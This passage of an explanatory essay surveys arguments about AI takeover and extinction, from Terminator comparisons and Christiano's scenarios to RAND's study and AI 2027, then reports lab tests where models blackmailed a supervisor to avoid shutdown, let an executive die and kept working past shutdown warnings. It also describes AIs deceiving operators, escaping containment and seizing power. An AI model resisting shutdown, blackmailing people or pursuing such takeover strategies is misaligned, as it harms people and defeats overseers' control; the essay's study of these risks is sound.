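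Yudkowsky would also expect a superintelligence to avoid alarming its operators. Harris told him that the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson planned to unplug a misbehaving AI or shoot it. Yudkowsky replied that if Tyson were in a box with someone less intelligent pointing a gun at him, he wouldn't start by making demands. To illustrate the point, Yudkowsky had twice played a boxed AI in a text chat and offered the volunteer $10 or $20 for refusing to let him out. Both volunteers let him out, and he never revealed how he did it. Two volunteers with so little money at stake are weak evidence about professional operators, but the game does show how Skynet might have avoided a fight. Skynet's behaviour makes more sense for an AI that people discover before it is ready, because it must then fight or accept shutdown.

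skluug's most serious charge is that denying the likeness is "fundamentally dishonest". The essay guesses that many advocates reason, perhaps unconsciously, that people find *Terminator* silly, that they don't want people to find AI risk silly, and that they should therefore say the two are different. skluug does not accuse them of deliberate deception, but thinks they care too much about the effect of their words and too little about whether they are true. The tactic also seems short-sighted to skluug, because people find the film silly largely because it has an AI exterminating humanity. An advocate who denies the likeness and then describes an AI exterminating humanity will sound confused or evasive.

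The essay has no direct evidence of anyone's reasons for denying the resemblance, and Matthews seems to have made an ordinary mistake. In what appears to be his reply beneath the essay, he thanked skluug for the feedback and said he had not seen the film in a while. People can also honestly say that AI risk is unlike *Terminator* if they mean that a superintelligence would win without a war. The denial is false only if it is about motive in the early films.

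### The part of the story that happens offscreen

Yglesias took up skluug's argument about a month later. He wrote that the AI risk in the films comes from the nuclear attack, which happens offscreen, and not from Arnold Schwarzenegger's android. A BBC article had reassured readers that AI systems were far from being able to control a body. Yglesias called this a red herring, because a computer can obviously fire a missile. He thought the important question was whether an AI could start learning as quickly as Skynet does. He pointed to the rapid progress of AI in early 2022, and progress since then has strengthened his case.

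Yglesias also thinks the films are realistic about politics. In the second film, Sarah Connor tries to prevent the war by destroying the research that led to Skynet. In the third, she turns out to have only delayed it. He finds this plausible because the American military competes with those of Russia and China, and none of them will give up a powerful technology while its rivals pursue it. He concludes that someone has to solve the technical problem of building a safe superintelligence. Others might draw the opposite lesson from the same plot and try to negotiate a halt on all sides.

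Yglesias admits that neither film explains the problem as well as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which he says he only skimmed, but he argues that far more people will watch the films than read the book. Surveys and experiments could test whether mentioning the films makes people take the risk more seriously.

### Christiano's two scenarios

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), the post behind the Vox article, opens by saying that AI failure will probably not match the "stereotyped image" of a malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage. He did expect something closer to that image if AI advanced fast enough.

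Christiano's first scenario begins with the gap between what people can measure and what they want. A police force can reduce reported crime by preventing crimes or by discouraging people from reporting them. Machine learning is very good at raising a measured score, and can do so by either kind of method. He imagines companies that profit by manipulating their customers, police who create a false sense of security, and advisers who falsely persuade investors that their money is having an effect. People could correct such problems for a while, but eventually the system would become too complicated for them to understand. Many would be getting richer, and there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. Humanity would go out "with a whimper", slowly losing its influence over the future.

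The second scenario starts during training, when developers repeatedly adjust a model and keep the changes that improve its score. A model that only tries to do its task will score well, but so will one that seeks influence, because pleasing its trainers is a good way to get it. Rewarding models that seem nice won't solve this problem, since seeming nice also helps a model gain influence. Such systems would make themselves useful for years, until society depended on them so heavily that it could not recover if many failed at once. They would then have less reason to behave. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack might set off a chain of failures. Christiano expects "lots of obvious destruction", after which people probably couldn't get rid of the systems that remained. Or there might be no visible disaster, and military leaders would give an order and find that nobody carried it out.

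Matthews's article, the most prominent to deny the likeness to Terminator, was partly about Christiano's second scenario. Matthews took "influence" to mean skill at persuading people. As skluug points out, Christiano had already corrected this reading. He said that he counted "controls the military" as a central example of influence, and that the scenario "really is more like Terminator". In the same discussion he agreed that robot armies were an important part of it, although he expected people to lose control before any such army could defeat a united humanity.

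One reader doubted that influential AI systems would let society collapse, because they would have the most to lose. All the world's leaders could launch coups on the same day, but nobody expects them to. Another reader replied that something similar happened in China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power with little coordination. A shared crisis can give many systems a reason to act at the same time, even if they have no common plan.

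Timing remains a big difference between the films and the real concern. Skynet's operators try to switch it off 25 days after it goes online. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared delegating work to AI with taking on 100 billion employees. In his scenario, by the time people wanted to reverse the decision, nearly all of those doing anything in the world would be AIs that didn't want it reversed and could prevent it.

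### Whether intelligence brings a drive to dominate

Piper, Harris and Matthews all think that AI could be catastrophic. But in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued that the fear of an AI takeover was a mistake. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in human evolution, where intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain status and reproduce. In their view, intelligence is only an ability to pursue goals and doesn't supply them.

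Zador and LeCun use other intelligent animals to separate intelligence from the drive to dominate. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while males fight over mates. Female orangutans do not seek dominance either, but males sometimes compete for females. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct. AI systems did not evolve this way, so Zador and LeCun expect AI's intelligence to serve "whatever goals we set for it". They accept that people might use AI to fight a world war, but insist that the robots would remain under human command.

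Other sceptics have made similar arguments. Econlib quotes Caplan calling such scenarios "just paranoid", on the grounds that people design AI, like domesticated animals, to serve them. Michael Shermer, the publisher of Skeptic magazine, said that apocalyptic predictions have a "zero percent historical success rate". That record is weak evidence about extinction, since nobody would be left to record a correct prediction.

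Zador and LeCun are right that intelligence doesn't create a drive to dominate, and Bostrom would agree. The two sides disagree about what an AI would do once it had a goal. In *Can We Survive AI?* (2025), an episode of Harris's podcast Making Sense, Soares said that an AI "does not need to have a survival instinct" to realise that it has to survive to fetch the coffee. Yudkowsky had earlier made the same point to Harris about deception. A conman who wants only money will fool people to get it, even if he takes no pleasure in fooling them.

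How well the criticism applies to Skynet depends on why Skynet wants to survive, which the films leave open. If it values survival for its own sake, Zador and LeCun can fairly ask where it got such an instinct. But their point about evolution doesn't apply if Skynet wants to survive so that it can go on defending the country.

Some people might reply that engineers would forbid dangerous methods, citing the First Law of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's stories, under which a robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky told Sam Harris that a robot that took the laws literally would never get round to obeying an order, because there would always be a tiny chance of someone coming to harm in the meantime.

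He prefers to test such proposals on a task with no obvious moral content, which is to put two strawberries on a plate that are identical down to the level of their cells. Suppose that an AI cares only about this task and expects to succeed with a probability of 0.99. By disabling its off switch and fortifying the plate, it could raise that to 0.999. It would gain 0.009 and, by its own standard, lose nothing. If its designers made it count interference with people as a loss of k, it would leave the switch alone whenever

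k > 0.009.

A larger k is a harder solution than it looks, because the designers would have to define interference without leaving loopholes and then make sure that training gave the AI this preference. Yudkowsky thinks this is possible but difficult, and he worries that a careful version might take two years longer to build than a careless one.

The argument from instrumental convergence shows only that an AI with a goal has some reason to avoid shutdown, not that this reason would outweigh everything else the AI cares about. If training reliably produced a k large enough to outweigh it, Zador and LeCun would be right about how AI behaves, even though an AI doesn't need a survival instinct to resist shutdown. Laboratory tests can help settle whether training does this.

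Their premise about natural selection has also weakened. Training selects models too, and Christiano's second scenario describes how it might favour those that seek influence. Companies now train AI models on human writing, much of it by and about people who want to survive and dominate others. A model could pick up such attitudes without any evolutionary history.

### Whether "indifferent" is a loaded word

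Yudkowsky's line about atoms replaces the vivid picture of a machine that hates people with another, of a machine that treats them as raw material. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares Yudkowsky's outlook to the film-maker Werner Herzog's. Herzog's documentary *Grizzly Man* is about Timothy Treadwell, who tried to live gently among bears until one ate him. Herzog accuses him of not taking seriously the "overwhelming indifference of Nature". Carlsmith sees a similar mistrust in Yudkowsky's writing, extended from nature to intelligence itself, and calls this attitude "deep atheism".

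Carlsmith suggests that the expectation of indifference rests partly on a view about what is likely before looking at any evidence. Shaking a box of sand almost never produces a sandcastle, because a sandcastle is a very particular arrangement. If being good is also a very particular arrangement, then something that nobody has made good probably isn't good. It probably isn't evil either, because evil is also a particular arrangement, so indifference is the default.

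He calls this "far from a rigorous argument". The argument depends on what someone counts as good. A person who mainly wants a world without suffering should be pleased with most boxes of sand, which cannot suffer. Evidence can also quickly overturn a starting assumption of this kind. For example, most arrangements of atoms are not cars, but someone looking at a car has no reason to doubt that it is one.

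Developers choose an AI's training data and reward some kinds of behaviour over others, so they do not end up with a random mind. They may fail to make it kind, but the result depends on what training does, and a default view about random minds is little evidence of that. Yudkowsky's demand for cause and effect applies here as well. Hatred and kindness would both need a cause, and the human writing an AI is trained on contains plenty of both. "Indifferent" fairly describes one possible result, but the word is loaded when people treat indifference as the neutral assumption and ask for evidence only from those who expect something else.

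The word "indifference" can also make an AI sound less dangerous than the argument implies, because in ordinary speech someone who is indifferent to you ignores you. The bear in Herzog's film may not have cared about Treadwell's welfare, but it still wanted to eat him.

### The films and the argued risk compared

In the first two Terminator films, the AI's motive is close to the one described in the argument for AI risk. But its actions fit a weaker AI that people can still defeat much better than they fit the sudden attack that Yudkowsky and Soares expect. Goldstein and Christiano take that weaker case seriously.

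| | First two *Terminator* films | Yudkowsky and Soares | Christiano's second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | To remove a threat; the films don't make clear what Skynet wants to survive for | To gain resources and prevent interference or rivals | To gain influence, for any of a wide range of goals |
| Trigger | Skynet decides that all people are a threat (first film), or its operators try to switch it off (second) | The AI becomes nearly certain that it would win | A crisis strikes after society has come to depend on AI |
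| Speed | A nuclear attack within weeks of activation, then a war of about three decades | A sudden attack, perhaps after a long period of hiding | Years of growing dependence, then rapid collapse |
| Means | Nuclear missiles, then armed machines and forced labour | Methods that people may not foresee | Control of automated companies, police and armies |
| Balance of power | Close enough for people to win | Overwhelmingly in the AI's favour | People gradually lose the ability to take back control |
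| Human prospects | Most people die, but the survivors defeat Skynet | Everyone dies | People permanently lose control, and many may die |

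## Studies of how an AI could physically cause extinction

Skynet's nuclear attack kills three billion people, and the survivors win the war. Killing everyone would be much harder. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review, points out that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually all humans across the many environments they live in, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. Several researchers have studied whether an AI could do that.

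### RAND's search for a way

In May 2025 Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* for RAND, an American research organisation. Vermeer wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove this hypothesis by examining nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the planet. For each, they asked whether an AI could kill every human, leaving aside whether it would try.

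The report found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Nine countries have more than 12,000 warheads between them. Even if an AI launched them all, Vermeer writes, some people would probably survive the blasts, the fallout and the nuclear winter. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. The report also concluded that strict safeguards would stop an AI from causing a nuclear launch "at present", according to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026). Governments could weaken those safeguards by giving AI a role in launch decisions. That would not change the expectation that some people would survive, which depends on the size of the arsenals rather than how clever the AI is.

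A pandemic could come closer. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Reducing 8.3 billion people to 8,300 would require killing 99.9999% of them. He believes a deliberately designed disease could probably be almost completely lethal, but that some communities would isolate themselves and the AI would have to reach them another way. The report's conclusion, quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), was more tentative: the team could not determine whether such a pandemic was a likely extinction risk, but "cannot rule out the possibility".

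Ordinary climate change would leave people somewhere to live, perhaps near the poles. But factories can produce greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide, and the team concluded that enough of these gases would make the whole planet uninhabitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". It adds that AI's role is unclear, since a human group could in principle attempt the same thing.

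The team had therefore found one scenario that might refute its hypothesis and another that it could not rule out. Vermeer sums up the findings fairly in saying that it would be very hard, but not impossible, for an AI to cause extinction. The team also recognised that an attacker could combine methods, and that a small group of survivors would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

RAND lists four things that an AI would need:

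- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over key physical systems, such as chemical factories
- the ability to keep running without human maintainers
- the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough to succeed

Vermeer thinks an AI lacking any one of these four would fail, but he finds it plausible that someone could build an AI with all of them, perhaps unintentionally. He still opposes halting AI development because people care a great deal about its benefits.

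An AI could adopt the objective of causing extinction for instrumental reasons, such as preventing rivals, even though the objective sounds hostile and Vermeer calls his imaginary AI "superevil". The report also says that extinction would not be plausible unless someone sought it. That is true of the three methods the team studied, which all require a sustained and concealed effort, but not of waste heat, which could kill everyone as a side effect.

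### Whether an AI would have to kill everyone at once

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that works on extinction risks, replied that RAND had asked the wrong question. It saw no reason why an advanced AI should limit itself to three methods that humans had thought of. More importantly, it argued, conquerors seldom take power by killing all their subjects. In May 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the country's nine million people, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI might similarly take control by showing its strength, spreading false stories or paying people to help. It could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

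The Rotterdam figure overstates how easily people surrender. The Netherlands had already been fighting an invading army for several days, and most Dutch people could expect to survive an occupation. People who thought an AI meant to kill them all would have much less reason to surrender, as Levin argued in his reply to Greenblatt. An AI that wanted a quick surrender would have to hide its intentions or offer believable terms.

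The Observatory is right, though, about what an AI could do after taking power. Isolated communities are the main obstacle to extinction in RAND's pandemic scenario, and an AI that ruled the world could spend decades looking for them. It could also stop people from growing food. RAND's results are therefore some evidence against a sudden extermination by an AI that does not yet control much, at least if it uses methods people already understand. We can learn little from them about an AI that takes power first.

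### Why an AI would need robots first

RAND, like AI Impacts, concluded that killing most people would almost certainly shut down the infrastructure that AI relies on. An AI that attacked too early would stop running while some isolated people were still alive, leaving nothing to hunt for them.

*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that every scenario must address this problem. An AI without robots could destroy both humanity and itself, or rule over people and make them work. To kill everyone and remain in control, it would need machines to run and repair everything it depends on.

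This explains why nanotechnology features in Yudkowsky's early warnings. Tiny machines that copied themselves could be ready within weeks and stay hidden until the attack. The essay says that many people find both nanotechnology and superintelligence unlikely, and the combination even more so, so it tries to do without them. In its scenario, an AI secretly governs one country through a human puppet, spends about a year building robots there, partly underground, and then attacks the rest of the world. The essay says that the robot economy would have to grow to about the size of the whole world economy, and that hiding it could be difficult.

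An AI might manage with much less. Suppose that it has 10 million chips, which fail at a steady rate and last six years on average. The share still working after 20 years is

e^(−20/6) ≈ 0.036,

or about 360,000 chips. It could therefore have decades in which to learn to make new ones. It could not wait that long for electricity, cooling and repairs, so robots would have to be able to provide those on the day that people died. A few automated power stations and data centres, with the tools to build more, might be enough to start with.

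The constraint applies only to an AI that must survive to get what it wants. A hostile AI that cared only about killing people might accept its own destruction. An AI that expected its developers to delete it tomorrow might have little to lose, and a confused one might overlook the constraint. Terrorists who used an AI as a tool would not need it to survive. Any of these could kill billions of people, but extinction would be less likely without machines to continue the killing.

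The timing of an attack would therefore be a clue to its motive. An indifferent AI with long-term goals has good reason to wait until it can maintain itself without human help. If an AI attacked while it still depended on human engineers, hostility, desperation or a mistake would be a better explanation.

There should also be visible signs beforehand, because robots would have to learn to run mines, power stations, factories and eventually chip plants without human help. Mohseni proposed tracking this independence for a different reason, to see how long people could still bargain with AI. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* presents the many physical limits a superintelligence would have to overcome as reassuring, because they create "multiple natural checkpoints". But these checkpoints would be useful only if someone were prepared to stop at them. Companies have ordinary commercial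 reasons to automate power stations, so more automation would not reveal what an AI intended.

Soares made this point in a September 2026 CNN article carried by Scripps News. He called robots that can build energy infrastructure and more robot factories "a new mechanical life form". He said people could "silently cross the point of no return", after which the AI could refuse to be turned off. According to the article, however, Elon Musk had repeatedly missed his own deadlines for selling humanoid robots, and his robots were not building one another, so by this measure the point of no return had not yet arrived.

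### AI 2027 and the objection from better defences

The best-known detailed scenario is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of its two endings, the United States refuses to slow down because it is racing China. By December 2027 an American AI called Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup, but it waits because people might still be able to "pull the plug". According to a footnote, a few years' delay would lose it only a tiny sliver of the universe, whereas a failed coup might stop it permanently. Christiano used the same fact about the universe's size to argue that an AI could spare people and lose very little.

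People then build the robots themselves. Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is developing terrifying weapons, and Chinese AIs make the matching argument in Beijing. By the end of 2028, special economic zones are producing a million robots a month. The scenario's authors estimate that such an economy would double in about a year if it had to support itself. At that rate, the factories would make another

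12 million × (2^1.5 − 1) / ln 2 ≈ 32 million

robots by the middle of 2030, about one for every 260 people on Earth. The scenario implies a larger number, because trade with humans speeds up the growth. Nobody conceals these robots. The AIs hide only their intentions.

In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs agree on a shared successor, Consensus-1, which people believe will serve both countries. It builds factories and solar panels around human settlements for about three months. Then it finds people "too much of an impediment" and kills nearly all of them in hours with biological weapons, while drones find the survivors. It keeps scans of the victims' brains, and later creates human-like creatures that sit in offices and approve of everything it does. The AI kills people because they are in its way, but the creatures suggest that it also has a distorted interest in them.

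Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, doubts that the attack would work. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025) he argues that the scenario gives one AI godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. Yet the same scenario has medicine advancing fast enough to cure cancer and ageing by 2029. He thinks that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, that immediate detection could cut it by a factor of 3, and that stronger immunity could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together these make

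4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

A person with measles infects perhaps 12 to 18 others when nobody is immune, and an outbreak dies out once the average falls below one. An 18-fold reduction in transmission would be just about enough to stop measles, but the 10-fold reduction in Buterin's more cautious estimate would not.

He argues that a good chance of partial failure would discourage an AI that already had a powerful position to lose, though he does not promise that people would win. This fits Agent-5, which values reliability far above speed. However, such an AI might wait longer and use the time to undermine the defences.

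Buterin also lists three conditions for his defences to work. The AI must not control the organisations that provide local security, it must be unable to hack them all at once, and it must not control what people believe so completely that nobody tries to defend themselves. In *AI 2027*, the AI has captured governments and the media before it attacks, and its only serious rival has joined it. So Buterin mainly disagrees with the scenario about whether one AI, or a group of cooperating AIs, could gain such a lead. He recommends spreading the technology widely enough that no single AI could gain one.

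### Stories with and without an intention to kill

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, describes an AI that attacks before it can survive without people. A company called Galvanic trains a reasoning model called Sable, according to SuperSummary's guide to the book. Sable escapes its developers' control and later starts a pandemic. The disease comes in several waves, according to *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AI in Context's comparison of the book with a video version. Sable still needs human workers, so it does not try to kill everyone yet. Short of labour, the survivors come to rely more heavily on AI and robots. Once Sable no longer needs them, it transforms the planet for its own purposes, and humans go extinct.

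The pandemic thus helps Sable overcome the infrastructure constraint. In *Resources for Part II*, from the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the story "isn't a prediction" and that readers should not get too fixated on it.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician, wrote a set of stories to answer people who ask how AI could kill everyone. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies the stories by who, if anyone, intends the killing. "Omnicide" here means the killing of all or almost all humans, so it is slightly broader than extinction. The categories are omnicide that nobody intends, and omnicide intended by states, by institutions such as companies, by individuals, or by AI itself.

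In the first of these stories, robots gradually gain legal rights, do nearly all the work and become most of the world's consumers. Politicians promise to follow the advice of AI systems, and later AI systems hold office themselves. It becomes more profitable to cover farmland with solar panels than to grow food. Pollution that harms people does not matter to the machines. Most humans eventually starve, although no one set out to kill them. Some people protest violently, and the machines deliberately kill them "as pests".

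In three of the categories, the intention and any hatred are human, and the AI supplies the means. In one story, rival governments give fleets of drones fixed rules for retaliating, and a small violation grows into a global war that continues as people die out. In another, a robotics company attacks humanity while fighting governments. In a third, people who want humanity to end rehearse the attack in computer simulations.

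In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario of intentional killing, AI wipes out humanity in two stages. By imitating people, an AI that runs a social media service has picked up a human-like desire to survive. It obtains a more capable AI, and the two announce that they control the internet. A minority of people side with them, and a large part of humanity dies in the war that follows. The AIs then keep the survivors comfortable and entertained while secretly building an economy that can run without humans. When it is complete, they harvest the biosphere, including the humans, for materials and fuel. The first stage resembles a Terminator film, and the second is close to Soares's argument about resources.

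### Gradual disempowerment

Extinction might not require an attack. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that people could slowly lose control of the economy, culture and government even if no AI tried to seize power. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill those roles more cheaply, institutions lose much of their reason to keep people healthy, informed or satisfied.

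Each step could look sensible to the people taking it. A company that insisted on human managers would lose business to one that did not, and a country that held back might fall behind its neighbours. The changes could also reinforce one another, since people with less economic power would find it harder to influence laws. Christiano's first scenario is similar, but it relies more on AI getting better at satisfying misleading measures of success.

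People who lost their influence might still live for centuries on pensions that they had no power to protect. They would die out only if the land, food or energy they needed went to other uses, as in the story about farmland. One co-author of the paper told the Imagining the Digital Future Center that extinction could come quickly, as in *AI 2027*, or more gradually in this way. The AI researcher Toby Walsh considers a slow decline the most plausible of five well-known scenarios, according to The Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?*. In his version, unemployment, misinformation, political division and artificial companions wear society down.

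People might not let this happen. They would start with control of votes, property and armies, and AI systems that truly served them could warn them of the danger. Kulveit and colleagues have to show that competition would overcome these protections everywhere, including in countries that saw the problem early. But their argument does not depend on any AI having a harmful goal, so it would remain a concern even if tests showed that AI models were entirely obedient.

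The scenarios differ more in how people die than in whether machines must first become self-sufficient.

| Scenario | Why people die | How they die | Need for self-sufficient machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | They impede the AI's expansion | A sudden biological attack, then drones | Needed before the attack |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's book | The AI wants to be safe from them and to use the planet | A pandemic in waves, then the transformation of Earth | Needed for extinction, but not for the pandemic |
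| Critch and Tsimerman, intended by AI | The AIs want materials and no longer need workers | A war, then extermination years later | Needed for the extermination, but not for the war |
| Critch and Tsimerman, intended by people | Governments, companies or individuals attack other people | Automated war or other deliberate attacks | Not always needed |
| Critch and Tsimerman, intended by nobody | Machines outcompete them for land | Mostly starvation | Needed, because machines run the economy |
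| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions stop needing them | Possibly the loss of food, land or energy | Needed for extinction |

### The dispute over missing details

In September 2026, after researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction, reporters asked exactly how AI would kill everyone. Coxon admitted that it was "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", the Los Angeles Times reported.

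Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, told CNN that a superintelligent AI might trick a person into making and releasing a virus, since many scientists already ask AI which experiments to run. Soares suggested that it might instead use an automated laboratory. In the same article, Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, doubted both ideas because biology requires many steps done in the right order and under the right conditions, and one mistake can ruin the result. If this were easy, he said, drug design would be easy too. He added that laws and police already control the supply of dangerous materials, which is why chemical weapons are rare even though their designs are public.

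Xing's point about biology is strong against an AI that has to succeed on its first attempt, but weaker against one with years of access to laboratories, since drug companies do find drugs after many failures. Laws restrain an AI only while the people who enforce them are neither deceived nor working for it.

Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, was used to support both sides in the discussion of nuclear weapons. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet and that Stuxnet did its damage only after someone brought it in on a USB drive. The Free Press Journal reports that Walsh cites Stuxnet to show that such isolation can fail. Both are right, because the attacker got in but needed a person's help. That makes persuasion, the last item on RAND's list, especially important. Soares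 thought the question was beside the point, since he worries about an AI that could start with almost nothing and build its own weapons.

Khlaaf objected mainly to this sort of answer. She said that scientific claims have to be falsifiable "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments", and Xing called appeals to an unfathomable superintelligence "handwaving". If the reply to every refuted method is that the AI would find another, no criticism can count against the claim.

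Stuart Russell defends such answers by comparing people to chimpanzees. Chimpanzees probably couldn't give all the right answers if someone asked how humans might wipe them out, he told AFP in an article carried by Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*. The example shows that people's failure to think of a method is poor evidence that none exists. But many sceptics doubt that AI will ever have the same advantage over people that people have over chimpanzees, and the example doesn't show that it will.

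A detailed plan would also prove less than it seems to. Suppose that a story has ten steps, and that each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones do. The chance that the whole story comes true is

0.8^10 ≈ 0.11.

Extinction could still be likely if there were many such routes. Finding one implausible step in *AI 2027* therefore does little to weaken the general argument. A vivid story also adds little support if readers accept it because each step sounds reasonable.

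The lack of a plan does count against extreme confidence. MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90%, and to justify that they need good reason to think that no physical obstacle would delay an AI long enough for people to respond. RAND found several obstacles, and saying that an AI would use methods nobody can imagine does not show how it would overcome those obstacles. Someone who puts the chance at 10% can allow for many failed attempts, but still needs a reason to choose 10% over 0.1%.

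Researchers can also partly meet Khlaaf's demand by testing some of the argument's claims before any catastrophe. They can check whether AI models harm people when the models benefit from it, and whether the models can hide a plan from their developers. Engineers can find out which power stations, mines and chip factories could run for a year without staff. To outlive humanity, an AI would need such facilities whichever weapon it used, unless it had invented something like nanotechnology.

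## Laboratory tests for harmful motives in AI models

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Agentic Misalignment*, a series of tests that gave AI models a chance to harm people. The philosopher David Thorstad describes the best-known test in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). A model works through a fictional company's emails and learns that a supervisor plans to shut it down at 5 p.m. Other emails reveal that he is having an affair. The model can threaten to expose him unless he cancels the shutdown.

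Anthropic tested sixteen models from several companies. Its own Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. The Next Web (2026) reports blackmail rates of 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. In an earlier version of the test, Claude Opus 4's only real options were to accept its replacement or try blackmail. When the model had ethical ways to protect itself, it generally preferred them, according to Anthropic, as quoted in Fortune (2025).

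In a more extreme test, an executive is stuck in a room with falling oxygen and temperature, and the model can let him die by keeping help from reaching him. *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a paper on AI agents that cover up crimes, reports that models often chose the lethal option. Anthropic itself called the scenario "highly improbable".

### What the models had to gain

These rates alone are not enough to identify a motive, so Anthropic also varied what the models stood to gain. In some runs, the company in the scenario had plans that conflicted with a goal the model had been given, such as serving American interests. In others, the only problem was that the company was about to replace the model. Either could be enough to produce harmful behaviour. When neither was present, the models almost never did harm. A hostile model would have had the same opportunity to do harm in those runs,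 so the comparison is good evidence against hostility.

The models' written reasoning often points to an instrumental motive. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical account of the blackmail results, reproduces an example. The model writes that its goal is to serve American interests, which it could not do if it were decommissioned. It admits that using the affair might count as blackmail, then decides to use it because "the stakes are high". Here a real model writes out the coffee robot's argument, although a model's written reasoning may not be what caused its behaviour.

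Some of the blackmail is harder to explain this way. Most models still attempted it when they had no explicit goal and the emails said their replacement would have the same aims. Some wrote that self-preservation was critical, and others expressed distrust of the executive because of his affair.

Sutradhar and Roger found the same thing in a November 2026 rerun, reported in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026). When given no goal, the Chinese model Qwen3.6-27B blackmailed the executive in 121 of 240 runs. The much smaller Qwen3-8B did so in 1 of 400.

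The researchers then gave various goals to a version of the larger model that they had trained further. It used blackmail in 11 of 60 runs (18%) with no goal, and in 23 of 60 (38%) when its goal was to get results without worrying about ethics. With three other goals, including keeping the firm's service to its clients unbroken, it used blackmail in 19 of 180 runs (about 11%).

If the model blackmailed people mainly because it had to keep running to achieve its goal, those three goals should have made blackmail more common. Only the goal that dismissed ethics increased it. The samples are small and come from one model, but the results suggest that a threatened AI may resort to blackmail without reasoning from any further goal.

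### Shutdown during a maths test

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran a simpler test with no victim. Thirteen models had to solve a list of maths problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, the model received a warning that its next request would trigger a shutdown. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

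He does not find this surprising, because the models had been told to finish a task and nothing indicated that a shutdown would do more than interrupt it. When the user's prompt instructed models to comply with a shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 2% of runs when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

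Google DeepMind's interpretability team thought the models were confused about which instruction mattered more. It rewrote the prompt to say shutdown came first and to explain how to comply, and three leading models stopped resisting altogether. They also complied when the prompt said they were about to be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. If they had valued survival for its own sake, that threat should have provoked the most resistance.

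A participant in a one-week project at BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, repeated both experiments on OpenAI's o4-mini. The model resisted in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's prompt and in none of 100 with DeepMind's wording. A hundred runs cannot rule out a low rate. If the true rate were 3%, the chance of seeing no resistance would be

0.97^100 ≈ 0.05.

The 15% also counts slightly against DeepMind's explanation, because Palisade's prompt had already asked the model to allow the shutdown "even if you have not completed the task", which most people would find clear enough.

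DeepMind's results count against a survival instinct but are compatible with instrumental reasoning, which doesn't require one. In another DeepMind experiment, the models always complied when the shutdown came after they had finished the maths, as an instrumental explanation predicts.

The remaining dispute is over how reassuring the rewritten prompt is. If a model's goals come only from its instructions, people can tell it to make allowing shutdown its first priority. That instruction would be less reliable if training had given the model a long-term goal of its own.

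Thorstad argues that Palisade's results are weak evidence that future AI would resist shutdown when continuing to run would cause a catastrophe. Continuing a maths test hurts nobody, Palisade studied only one task, and most of the resistance despite a direct instruction to allow shutdown came from Grok 4. These are fair objections to a forecast of catastrophe, but the test still shows that a model can work around a shutdown without ill will or an instruction to protect itself.

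### Contempt for humans after training on bad code

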